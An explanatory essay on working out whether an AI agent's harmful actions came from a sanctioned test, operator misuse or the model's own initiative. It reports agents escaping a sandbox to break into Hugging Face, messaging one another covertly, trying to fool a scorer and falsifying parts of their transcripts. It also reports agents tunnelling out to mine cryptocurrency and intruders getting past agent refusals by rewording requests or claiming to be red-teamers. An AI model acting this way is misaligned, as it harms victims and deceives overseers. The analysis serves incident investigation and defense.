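# Telling, after the fact, whether an AI agent's harmful actions came from a sanctioned test, operator misuse or the model's own initiative

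## What has to be told apart, and what counts as evidence

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructs the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it does not identify the agent's owner or a motive, and the company did not know which model the attacker had used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skill.

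An AI agent can break into a company's servers because its owner approved a test, because its owner is a criminal, or because the agent took a step nobody had asked for. The damage may look much the same to the victim in each case, so victims, courts, regulators and developers have to work out the cause from whatever evidence is left.

### Agents and the people who run them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. The model by itself only produces output, mostly text. Software called the harness (some researchers call it scaffolding) gives the model tools, passes its commands to a computer, feeds the results back and usually records the exchange. The record of one run, called a transcript, holds the instructions, the commands, their results and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before it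 acts.

The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and gives it its task. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator from the vendor, the company that hosts the model and answers the agent's calls to it. OpenAI was both in the July case. More often they are different parties, and the evidence is split between them. The vendor can see each call to the model and the account that made it, but not what the agent does in the world. The victim can see the agent's actions but not the account behind them.

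Developers also set agents to hack on purpose, to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. They commonly use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string called the flag. These tests normally run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems, and developers often switch off the safeguards that would make a public model refuse. An agent in a test therefore runs the same kinds of commands as an agent used by a thief.

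### Three explanations, four questions

A sanctioned test is an exercise approved in advance by someone with the authority to do so. The scope of the approval is the systems, methods and times it covers. Operator misuse is harm the agent does at the direction of an operator who had no right to order it. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The model's own initiative covers any harmful step that neither the operator's instructions nor the task called for or permitted.

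That last definition is wider than some. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) limits "misbehavior" to cases in which the model intentionally pursues goals contrary to its developer's intentions, which excludes bugs and incompetence. The wider definition is easier to apply, because outsiders can seldom establish what a model intended but have a better chance of establishing what it was told.

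A third party can also cause an agent's harmful actions by planting instructions in text the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data. The operator did not ask for that, and it would be odd to call it the model's own idea. An investigator therefore has to rule out prompt injection before concluding that the model acted on its own initiative.

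The larger difficulty is that people treat the three explanations as rivals when they answer different questions:

1. Who ran the agent?
2. Did anyone permit this particular action, and did that person have the authority to permit it?
3. Did the instructions call for it?
4. What did the model have reason to know?

Identifying the operator does not establish whether the action was permitted. An approval does so only if it came from someone entitled to give it. A developer can authorize attacks on machines in its own sandbox, but only the owner of a real database can authorize an attack on that database. Instructions may also be too vague to call for any particular action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a vignette in which a user asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts. The user neither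 ordered nor ruled out the hacking, so whether this is misuse or the model's initiative depends on how much a bare goal can be taken to authorize.

What the model had reason to know matters because the same command can be harmless in a simulation and a crime outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag runs whose prompts described the environment to Claude models as a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked it instead. It recognized in its reasoning that the company was real and carried on. "Reason to know" is a better test here than "believed" because it depends on the evidence in front of the model, which anyone with the transcript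 can read. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, although Anthropic concluded in September that the environment offered clear evidence of the real internet.

Knowledge is seldom a yes-or-no matter, though the others more or less are. Listing approval of the exercise and permission for the act in separate columns makes the overlap clear.

| Event | Approved exercise? | Did the target's owner permit the act? | Did the instructions call for it? |
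|---|---|---|---|
| An agent captures the flag inside its sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | No | No, only for hacking within the test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks the real company | Yes | No | Unclear: the prompt set no limits on where to look |
| A spy group directs Claude Code at its targets | No | No | Yes |
| The fictional agent robs a bank to "generate money quickly" | No | No | Unclear |

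The Hugging Face intrusion happened during an approved test, but the intrusion itself was not approved. In the same passage of its technical report, OpenAI described the testing as routine and the models' actions as "unintended". Knowing only that it was a test therefore explains very little about the break-in.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence distinguishes between two explanations when it would turn up often if one were true and rarely if the other were. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence under one explanation divided by the probability of finding it under the other. Bayes' rule then gives how much the evidence should change a person's opinion.

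posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are what the odds should be after taking it into account. In a courtroom scheme that *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley, the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds.

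Some evidence distinguishes a real test from misuse much better than other evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the phrase "authorized red team" (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weak spots) appears in the prompts of 95% of real tests and 60% of misuse sessions. The phrase is then about 1.6 times as likely to appear in a real test (0.95 / 0.60). Suppose also that a signed record of the test's scope, lodged before the event, exists for 80% of real tests and 0.5% of misuse sessions. The record is then 160 times as likely to exist for a real test (0.80 / 0.005). An investigator who started with a 20% probability of a test (odds of one to four) would raise it to about 28% after reading the phrase, or to about 98% (odds of forty to one) after finding the signed record instead.

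Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. With these numbers, a prompt without the phrase is eight times as likely in a misuse session as in a real test (0.40 / 0.05), while a missing scope record favors misuse by a factor of about five. The phrase's absence would therefore be stronger evidence than its presence, but only until abusers learned that leaving it out looked suspicious. Three words are easy to type, so the share of misuse sessions containing the phrase would then rise from 60% toward 95%, and the ratio would fall toward one. The signed record remains useful evidence as long as it is hard to forge or backdate.

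A high ratio can still leave the explanation improbable. If the prior odds on a test were one in a thousand, the same signed record would raise its probability to only about 14%. Reading "this evidence is 160 times more likely if it was a test" as "it is 160 times more likely that it was a test" is the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) warns expert witnesses in England and Wales against it.

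The Regulator also requires that the propositions under comparison exclude each other. "It was a sanctioned test" and "the model did it on its own initiative" can both be true, because an agent can exceed its instructions during a test, so a likelihood ratio between them is meaningless. Investigators therefore have to ask separately whether there was an approved exercise and whether the act went beyond the agent's instructions. Evidence that is strong on one question may be worthless on the other. If testers file scope records equally often for runs in which the agent later exceeds its instructions and runs in which it doesn't, the existence of a record has a likelihood ratio of one on whether this agent exceeded them. The record's contents may still help if they list the permitted systems.

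For the same reason, the Regulator tells experts to distinguish the source of a trace from the activity that produced it and from the offence. Matching an attack to an account is a finding about source. Establishing which commands the agent ran, and in what order, is a finding about activity. The court decides questions about the offence, such as whether anybody was reckless or dishonest, and an expert on logs has no special standing to answer them.

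Digital investigators rarely put numbers on the strength of their evidence. Gruber (2025), in *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, finds likelihood ratios only in niches such as matching a photograph to a camera by its noise pattern. Lund and Iyer (2017), both statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raise a deeper objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argue that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and does not justify handing one person's ratio to another, and that an expert who reports a ratio must also show how far it would shift under other reasonable assumptions. The objection applies strongly to agent incidents, which are few and unlike one another, so a figure of 160 in a real case would be mostly guesswork. Investigators can still ask how often the same evidence would appear if the other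 story were true, and that is enough to show that a phrase in a prompt is weak evidence.

### What a record can prove

Most of the evidence in these cases is files, which are easy to change. The usual protection is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Investigators pair hashes with a chain of custody, a running record of who handled the evidence. NIST's glossary entry for *chain of custody* lists each handler, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose as parts of that record.

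Both protections start late. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) points out that someone can alter evidence before anyone hashes it, or alter it afterward, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. It advises hashing as close to collection as possible and storing the hashes where people with access to the evidence cannot change them. In an agent incident, the operator's harness often writes the log, so the party under suspicion may have had sole access to it for days before an outsider hashed it.

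Even a perfect hash shows only that a record has not changed since a certain moment, not that the set of records is complete. Anthropic reported three incidents after first searching some 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million. The first count would have been wrong even if every transcript in the first batch was intact. Records may also have been deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

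An authentic record may still contain false information. The committee notes in US Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that authenticating a computer's output establishes only that it came from the computer; the other side may still argue that the information is unreliable. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, for example, the transcripts accurately record a prompt stating that there was no internet access, but that statement was false.

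### Who wants which answer

Developers would generally rather admit that a test was badly configured than that a model behaved badly. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, after re-running the models and studying their internal activity, it called the behavior misaligned. This reversal is more credible than the first verdict because it went against the company's interest, but few outsiders could have forced it. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

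An operator who misused an agent gains if the harm is blamed on a sanctioned test or on the model itself. A California law, AB 316, limits the second defense. Under the text analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not plead that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date and notes that the rule applies to civil actions. According to *California AB 316*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, and that claim has to be checked against the transcripts.

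Victims urgently need to know who operated the agent, because somebody has to stop it and say where the stolen credentials went. Beyond that, their interests differ. A victim who wants help with the cleanup is better off if the harm came from a failed test at a cooperative company than if it came from an anonymous thief. One who wants damages will look for an explanation that makes someone who can pay liable. Outside investigators have less at stake. In August, staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior, which they described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to cover the conditions of the incident and the safeguards in force as well as the agent's reasoning.

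People who work on these cases disagree about which evidence should decide them. Some trust the traces that an agent leaves on systems its operator does not control. Others rely on the transcript, which records the agent's instructions. Still others hold that only permission filed before the test began can distinguish an authorized tester from a criminal. Engineers who worry about doctored files want tamper-evident logs, which expose later changes, and attestation, a signed statement, often from the hardware, about which model was running. Some researchers doubt that any record of a run can explain it. They would re-run the model from chosen points in the transcript, altering what it sees, to find out what changes its behavior.

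## The view that traces left outside can identify the source

The case for starting with outside traces is that an operator usually can't delete, rewrite or withhold them, as it can its own logs. Such traces include the victim's firewall log, a cloud provider's sign-in records and a file that a scanning service copied. They also come first in practice, because a victim has them before it knows whose transcripts to ask for.

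An agent that escapes a sandbox leaves many traces outside it, because it has to work through other people's machines and each owner keeps separate records. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on the victim's own platform. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study by an AI security company, draws on 510 files from two of those repositories. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can still retrieve them. OpenAI could not have erased that material on its own. The agents' transcripts were less secure against tampering, since METR found that some agents had worked out how to falsify small parts of theirs.

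Network logs record addresses, hostnames and times. A stolen credential, such as a password or an access token, links the place it was stolen from to every place the thief later used or stored it. A staging account, where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data between steps, links all the attacks that pass through it. Timing can connect events on two systems when nothing else does. A match is most convincing when it involves a secret, because a bystander could not have produced it.

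### From traces to a responsible party

Security specialists use the term "attribution" for tracing an attack to its source. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide it into three levels. The technical level covers how the intrusion worked, the operational level covers the attack's overall architecture and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who is responsible and why they did it. Investigators need not work through the levels in that order. Technicians can use a suspicion about who might attack to decide where to look, and a newly found file can overturn a theory about the whole operation.

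The motive for an intrusion tends to be more uncertain than its mechanism. Investigators can work out the mechanism from files and logs, but they can get at the motive only by forming and testing hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan warn that even a mass of forensic artifacts may leave the strategic question as uncertain as before. They also argue that attribution comes in degrees rather than being either solved or unsolved. Its quality depends on skill, time and the resources that the damage seems to justify, so a company that sees little harm may never investigate.

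Their scheme fits attacks by people, because once investigators find the group behind an intrusion, its interests explain much of why it attacked. But the organization that ran an AI agent may have had no reason to attack the victim and no idea that an attack was under way, so correctly identifying the organization can explain almost nothing about why the attack happened.

### Planted clues

The usual objection to relying on outside traces is that attackers can leave false ones. In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, cites press reports that the attack shut down display monitors, the Wi-Fi and the Games' website before the opening ceremony. Kaspersky's analysts had access to an affected server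 in a Pyeongchang hotel. Analysts at other companies had noticed similarities with Chinese groups and with Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

The evidence that Lazarus had made Olympic Destroyer looked good. The malware's file wiper overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, much as an earlier Lazarus program had done, though Securelist considered that a weak link. The Rich header was a stronger one. It is an undocumented block of data that Microsoft's build tools write into a program, listing the tools and versions used to make it. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to the Lazarus program's, which suggested that the same group had built both.

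However, the header did not fit the program. It listed Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. Building the same code with the 2010 tools produces a completely different header. Kaspersky's analysts concluded that somebody had copied the old header in to incriminate Lazarus. They then found a second copy of the wiper with a header that looked genuine. According to its timestamp, which can also be forged, the developers had compiled this copy shortly after the attack on the hotels. It also lacked the first version's hour-long delay before shutdown. The analysts guessed that the developers had been in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header.

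The Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was too gloomy when he told reporters that "attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018), as his own colleagues had just caught the forgery. But detecting forged traces does not show who forged them. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still treated the source as an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, but anybody can become a customer of those companies. The British government did not publicly blame Russia for a series of attacks on the Olympic and Paralympic Games until October 2020, in a statement listed by CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research center.

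A copied header is weak evidence because, like a phrase typed into a prompt, it is easy to fake, but making the rest of the program consistent with it takes real work. The best traces are those that must match across several systems, including some the attacker can't reach. A thief who wanted to pass off a burglary as a runaway AI test could easily scatter the name of a benchmark through the files, but would find it far harder to get matching entries into an AI company's own logs.

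### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The attack grew out of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents could install software packages from their sandbox through an internal server called Artifactory. In May and June, agents in training and test runs had already abused that server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4, OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

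By the next day, agents were exchanging messages by a new route and reaching the public internet. They stored files in an account belonging to a customer of an artifact-hosting company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud service, had left exposed, and used it as a base. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the others. From July 11 to July 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. METR later established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

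Hugging Face could see the attack only from the receiving end. Its detection system, which uses AI models to sort security signals, flagged the compromise, and the company disclosed it on July 16. Hugging Face described an autonomous framework that appeared to be built on a security-research harness and worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It had not identified the model but mentioned two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model (a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed) and an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both fitted an outside criminal much better than a developer's test. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. Given what anyone had seen before July 2026, a criminal was the sensible first guess.

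Much of what Hugging Face later learned depended on some of the agents' logs, which its staff retrieved while shutting the attack down. The logs were on the launchpad, a machine that belonged to neither company. In a technical timeline of July 27, Hugging Face matched them with its own platform records and recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Doing this by hand would have been impractical, so the company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the encrypted material, and built an AI-assisted process to reconstruct the order of events.

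The volume made the evidence richer but also harder to interpret, because thousands of failed attempts surrounded the few that worked. Misleading clues can also arise without anyone planting them. SANS, a security training organization, describes the event log as polluted with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs for hiding an intruder.

### How the two investigations met

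On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the date as July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.) On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual API calls connected with Artifactory. Staff traced the calls to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They had little reason to see one, because the alert concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

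The investigation led to the Organization 1 account, where the agents had been keeping material for their attacks. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from the account, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. It also said its investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. According to Willison, OpenAI then realized that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

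The three matches were not equally strong. As a precaution, Hugging Face had begun replacing many more secrets than those it knew to be stolen, so a credential that had already been replaced might have had nothing to do with the theft. OpenAI's report treats that match as evidence only that a common incident was possible. The staging account was better evidence. Its login details had been exposed in public, so other intruders could have used it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for two unrelated intruders to use the same account against the same victim in the same week. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, but only for someone who knew whose server it was. OpenAI had found the credentials inside the staging account, so those two matches were not independent, and multiplying the three likelihood ratios would overstate the case. Even so, the three matches together made any other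 explanation unlikely.

OpenAI, the suspect, helped the identification by cooperating. The match came a week after the last recorded action and began with an alert about something else. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the account, but it would have had to work out what they meant through Organization 1, outside experts or the police.

Cooperation also makes the evidence less independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to be skeptical of OpenAI's story until someone corroborated it, on the grounds that a model powerful enough to escape and hack a partner is good advertising. The outside traces partly address that worry, since Hugging Face had replaced the two credentials before OpenAI called about them.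 HiddenLayer gathered its files without help from either company, but it concedes that studying files cannot by itself prove where they came from.

### Alerts matched by the clock

The developers of ROME, an agent model trained on Alibaba's servers, at first misread the traces it left, even though the traces and their source were both in house. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The alerts were for attempts to probe the internal network and for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team treated the violations as a conventional security incident, perhaps a misconfigured network or an outside intruder.

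The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its records of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the calls that produced the traffic. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection through which an outside machine can send commands back past a firewall. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. None of the task prompts included instructions to open tunnels or mine.

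Simple arithmetic explains why repeated coincidence in time is persuasive. Suppose the suspect episodes take up a fraction *p* of the running time, and *n* alerts have some unrelated cause and occur at independent moments. The probability that all of them fall within those episodes is

*p*ⁿ

With invented values of *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 5, the probability is one in 100,000. The argument weakens if the alerts come in bursts, because ten alerts from one burst count as roughly one event. It fails when *p* is close to one, as in a large training run where some agent is always calling a tool. Investigators then have to match the machine and the episode as well as the minute.

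The team could not tell from the firewall log alone whether the traffic came from an outside intruder or its own agent. Timing and the model's logs showed which process had sent the traffic, but the team needed the prompts to show that nobody had requested it. The paper attributes the behavior to side effects of tool use during reinforcement learning. An outside investigator would also have to search what the agent had read to rule out prompt injection, including material from the more than 20,000 public code repositories behind its training tasks. The developer held all these records, so the case demonstrates the method well but does little to show that it can work without relying on the suspect.

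### Why style is a weak clue

Analysts learn a lot about human hacking groups from their habits, such as a favorite tool or a recurring mistake. Shared tools have always made this kind of evidence less reliable. Two components of Olympic Destroyer had much code in common with other malware only because their developers had all built on Mimikatz, an open-source program for stealing passwords.

A shared model makes code style an even weaker clue to the source, by a wide margin, because the model writes the code for all of its operators. If an expert had recognized the style of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face files, the operator could still have been any customer who had got round the commercial version's safeguards. Recognizing the unreleased research model would have pointed to OpenAI, unless the model had been stolen, but outsiders had no samples of its work to compare. An operator can also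 tell a model to imitate another group's code, which makes forgeries like the one in Olympic Destroyer easier.

The quality of an agent's work also varies, whereas analysts usually rate an adversary by its best work. On a single day, the Hugging Face operation produced sound encryption built from standard libraries, a signature check assembled by hand and an eight-line credential stealer with almost no error handling. HiddenLayer concluded that the sophistication of individual tools gave no indication of who was behind them.

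The same files suggested a very capable attacker with hardly any memory. It had written one chain of credential steps at least three times, and it guessed filenames in sequence when a directory listing would have supplied them. HiddenLayer offered several explanations, including short context windows (limits on how much text a model can take in at once), sandboxes that reset between runs and many copies of a model working in parallel. Given METR's count, parallel copies are a large part of the explanation. Hugging Face had far more data when it wrote its timeline, but it still described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent" in the singular.

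### Permission, instructions and motive

Outside traces linked two investigations and identified OpenAI as the operator, which is much more than skeptics of attribution would have predicted. They did not establish that OpenAI had approved a test. Any approval would have been an internal decision at OpenAI, and the attack would have left much the same traces on Hugging Face's servers without it. Hugging Face did know that it had not given permission itself.

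Investigators also could not determine the agents' instructions from the traces. The files contained references to the benchmark, which made a test more likely, but those references were compatible with an order to cheat, a ban on cheating or no guidance at all. OpenAI's instructions to the agents became known only through its own records.

Outside evidence came closest to misleading people about the agents' motive. In the timeline quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the challenges. This was a good inference, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. METR's team, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded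 instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and an outsider could hardly have distinguished between them using only the list of files taken.

HiddenLayer also found traces that could have supported a much worse explanation: tools for listing everything in a cloud account, searching stored disk backups and trying to get into a database, along with a change to a software image whose purpose it could not determine. A search for test answers did not explain these tools, and nothing in the files distinguished them from those of an attacker with broader aims. The company declined to draw conclusions about intent from them.

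Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. A prosecutor would need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and intended, and the victim's logs contain very little of it. Schneier also wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The hostname and the staging account would have identified that company just as well, but without its internal records, foreign officials would have had to guess whether it had ordered the attack.

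## The view that the agent's own session record shows who gave the orders

Traces on a victim's systems can lead to an operator, but they seldom show what the operator asked for. The commands hackers type by hand rarely include a reason, but hackers who use an agent have to tell it in ordinary language what they want, and the harness usually stores those words next to the commands that follow. The session record consists of this transcript, the agent's memory files, its standing instructions and any schedule on which it acts without a prompt. The argument is that these records together show whether a person directed an act.

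The session record also shows the operator's skill separately from the agent's. Anyone who reads the prompts can tell whether the operator was an expert or a beginner giving vague orders, but the victim sees only the agent's competent work. In the Hugging Face case, the sophistication of the tools did not reveal the source. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), this problem is general, because individuals with an agent can now sustain campaigns that needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

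### What an OpenClaw installation keeps

The most detailed study of such records concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine. The owner sends it messages through an app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can run shell commands, control a browser, send email and edit files. The study, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), examines what an investigator could recover from a computer that had been running OpenClaw.

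The researchers installed the program on a virtual Linux machine, carried out one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created, renamed or changed. They also read the program's source code to find where it stores data, and checked the recovered files against what they had typed. Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

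| Record | What it holds | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results | What came just before an action |
| Session index | The model, the chat channel and links between sessions | Who was talking to the agent, and whether another agent started the session |
| Workspace files | The agent's persona, standing instructions and memory | What the agent had been told earlier |
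| Schedules and run histories | Timed jobs and the times they ran | Whether a timer set off the action |
| Configuration backups | Earlier settings | Which tools and permissions the agent had at the time |
| Runtime logs | The start and end of runs and tool calls | Whether the transcript is complete |

The transcript is the most detailed of these. Each line has an identifier and a pointer to a parent line, so an investigator can follow the entries backward. Each tool call also has its own identifier, which reappears in the entry for its result. For shell commands, the result may include an exit code, which indicates whether the command worked.

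The transcript on disk contains more than the owner saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the owner, not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. An investigator who finds damning reasoning in the transcript therefore can't assume that the owner read it at the time.

### Tracing one action back to a person

Suppose that at 03:12 an OpenClaw agent at a small company uploads the customer database to a public file-sharing site. (The example is invented, but Gruber and Hilgert describe the records it uses.) The investigator first searches the transcripts for the upload command and uses the call's identifier to find its result. The exit code is zero, so the upload succeeded. The investigator then follows the chain of parent entries back to the nearest message labeled as coming from the user.

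That label can mislead when an OpenClaw agent hands part of a job to a subagent, because the subagent's transcript shows the task as a user message even though the main agent wrote it. The investigator has to find the session that started the subagent and continue from there. A message sent through Telegram is easier to tie to a person, because OpenClaw stores a header with the sender's name, handle and numeric ID.

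Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, and indeterminate. The same action, such as an upload, could fall into any of them.

If the owner wrote "put the customer database on the file site and send me the link", the owner directly instructed the upload. If the message was "make sure Dana has the customer data before her 8 a.m. meeting", the agent derived the upload from an ambiguous instruction, because nobody had said to make the data public.

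Now suppose the owner had only asked how much disk space was left, and the agent answered, noted in its reasoning that the database had no backup, and uploaded the database. If no message, memory file or schedule mentioned a backup, the agent initiated the upload. But if part of the transcript is missing, or the owner could have edited a memory file by hand just before the upload, its origin is indeterminate. OpenClaw's transcript records changes the agent makes to its files with its own tools, but not changes a person makes in a text editor.

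Nobody was sending the agent messages at 03:12, so an investigator who looked only for a recent prompt would find none and might conclude that the agent had acted by itself. But the schedule file could show a job, set for 03:00 every night, to copy customer data off the premises. A conversation from weeks before may show who created that job. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes led OpenClaw to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically. An investigator therefore has to look in both the schedule file and HEARTBEAT.md.

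The classification does not include prompt injection. If hidden text on a web page had ordered the upload, that text should be in the transcript as the result of a tool call. An investigator could find it there but would have to record it as a fifth possibility. Gruber and Hilgert call attribution an interpretive activity, and they did not test whether two examiners with the same files would choose the same class. I expect examiners would disagree most about whether the agent was following an ambiguous instruction or acting on its own idea.

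### Operators who posed as testers

An attack that an operator directly ordered may still be a sanctioned test. Operators who want an agent's help with a crime know this, and many tell the agent that they have permission. A hurried reader of the transcript might take that claim as evidence of a real test. In the cases that have come to light, other parts of the same record showed that the claim was a pretext.

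OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the largest single set of captured session logs. A server's owner found an intruder using it to attack others, and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory held more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with files from the breach of at least 14 companies. The intruder had presented the work as an authorized red-team exercise. Across all the sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one, and the intruder usually got past them by rewording the request.

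The intruder's later requests showed that this was not a sanctioned test. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude wrote up each successful break-in as a penetration-test report, with estimates of what the stolen data could earn. The intruder then obtained a list of ways to make money from it, including extortion and selling access, which a hired tester would have no use for. Most of the agents' refusals came at this stage. The logs did not show whether the intruder ever collected any money.

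The session records helped to identify the operator. He had asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, location and education, and he confirmed his home IP address while checking one of his own machines for a break-in. Investigators working only from the victims' side would have needed luck or a court order to learn this.

The evidence against the Aur0ra ransomware group depended more on where the sessions were found. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, found an exposed server associated with the group. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) reports that the server held 28 chat sessions with the agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool, from April 8 to May 21. The operators repeatedly told the agent that they were running a legitimate test, and when it refused, they restarted the conversation and made the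 claim again. In one chat, the agent reasoned that the work was legal because it was taking place in a test environment.

Restarting a conversation is weak evidence of crime, since real testers also run into mistaken refusals. The targets are stronger evidence. Gambit counted ten target organizations, and Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) reported that at least seven companies were breached. Those Reuters identified included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage-door manufacturer and a title company in Louisiana. An investigator can ask each of them whether it had hired a tester. The group also ran a site for leaking stolen data, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks*.

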